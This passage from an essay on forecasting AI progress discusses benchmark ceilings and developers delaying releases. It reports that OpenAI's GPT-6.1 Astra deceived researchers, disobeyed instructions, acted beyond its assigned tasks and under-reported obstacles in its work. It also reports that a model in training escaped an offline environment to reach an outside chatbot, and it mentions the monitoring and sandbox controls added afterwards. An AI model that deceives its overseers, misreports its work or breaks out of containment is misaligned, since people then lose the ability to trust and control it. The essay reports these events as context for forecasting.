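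The idea of two overlapping waves is harder to dismiss. Suppose each new method raises the time horizon tenfold over two years and then yields no further gains. If developers find a new method every two years, progress is a steady exponential with no visible ceiling, but if they find only two, it stops at a hundredfold. The data look the same in both cases until the third method is due. Anyone predicting either a ceiling or continued growth therefore needs a reason to think that developers will or won't run out of methods. Slower growth in computing is one possible reason for a slowdown, and METR's researchers have studied it separately.

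A chart of AI progress may also flatten because the test has become too easy. Models that can already do almost every task on it have little room to raise their scores, however much they improve. METR already had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models of 2026 well, so a plateau in its results would be weak evidence that progress had slowed.

### Delaying AI on purpose

AI developers have begun to delay their own products over fears like the product being too capable, a kind of concern that never held back Netflix's streaming service.

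OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. In late September, OpenAI said it had held the model back because the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

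Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to release the scrapped model. One of the problems remained. Infobae reports that both GPT-6.2 models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they met when they describe their work. OpenAI had meanwhile added controls, including a central system called Control Room that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

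OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models in September, after one reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the breach to 2 September. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the company noticed it on 20 September. Training restarted on 1 October, so the pause lasted about 11 days if it began when OpenAI noticed the breach.

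OpenAI now keeps its models off the internet during training and has them practise on stored copies of web pages, a change that may matter more than the pause. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI set AI agents to attack its own defences, they found weaknesses in almost every service that provided limited internet access. OpenAI intends to keep the block until it considers its safeguards adequate. If agents need practice on live websites to become reliable, the block could slow progress on the abilities that employers are waiting for.

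Restrictions on access can be brief too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI limited its most capable cybersecurity model to vetted security teams, then began selling models with comparable abilities to the public two weeks later. The public versions refuse more requests, and Infobae reports that they are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

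These delays are much shorter than the decades in the table, but they could add up. If a developer released three major versions a year and each one added seven weeks to the schedule, five years of progress would take seven. Competition makes long delays less likely. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said it would make sense to pace development, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money.

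How a delay affects forecasts of adoption and capability depends on what the developer stops. Holding back a release postpones adoption, but the developer's own staff can keep using the model, so the research feedback may continue. Pausing training postpones capability as well. Because GPT-6.1 Astra's problems concerned unsupervised work, delays like this one will probably affect agents in firms far more than chatbots.

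Governments have so far intervened mostly against particular products. Italy's data-protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there in March 2023, and the service returned about four weeks later. The damage was greater when California suspended Cruise's permits, because the company's robotaxi business never recovered.

Other technologies give a better idea of how long deliberate delays can last. In July 1974 American biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments. A conference in February 1975 agreed on conditions for resuming most of them, and American regulators approved the first drug made by gene splicing, human insulin, in 1982. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 and kept the ban for more than fifty years. Most AI developers' pauses so far have resembled the biologists' pause, in that the developers set conditions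 for restarting work. A law passed after a serious accident might last much longer.
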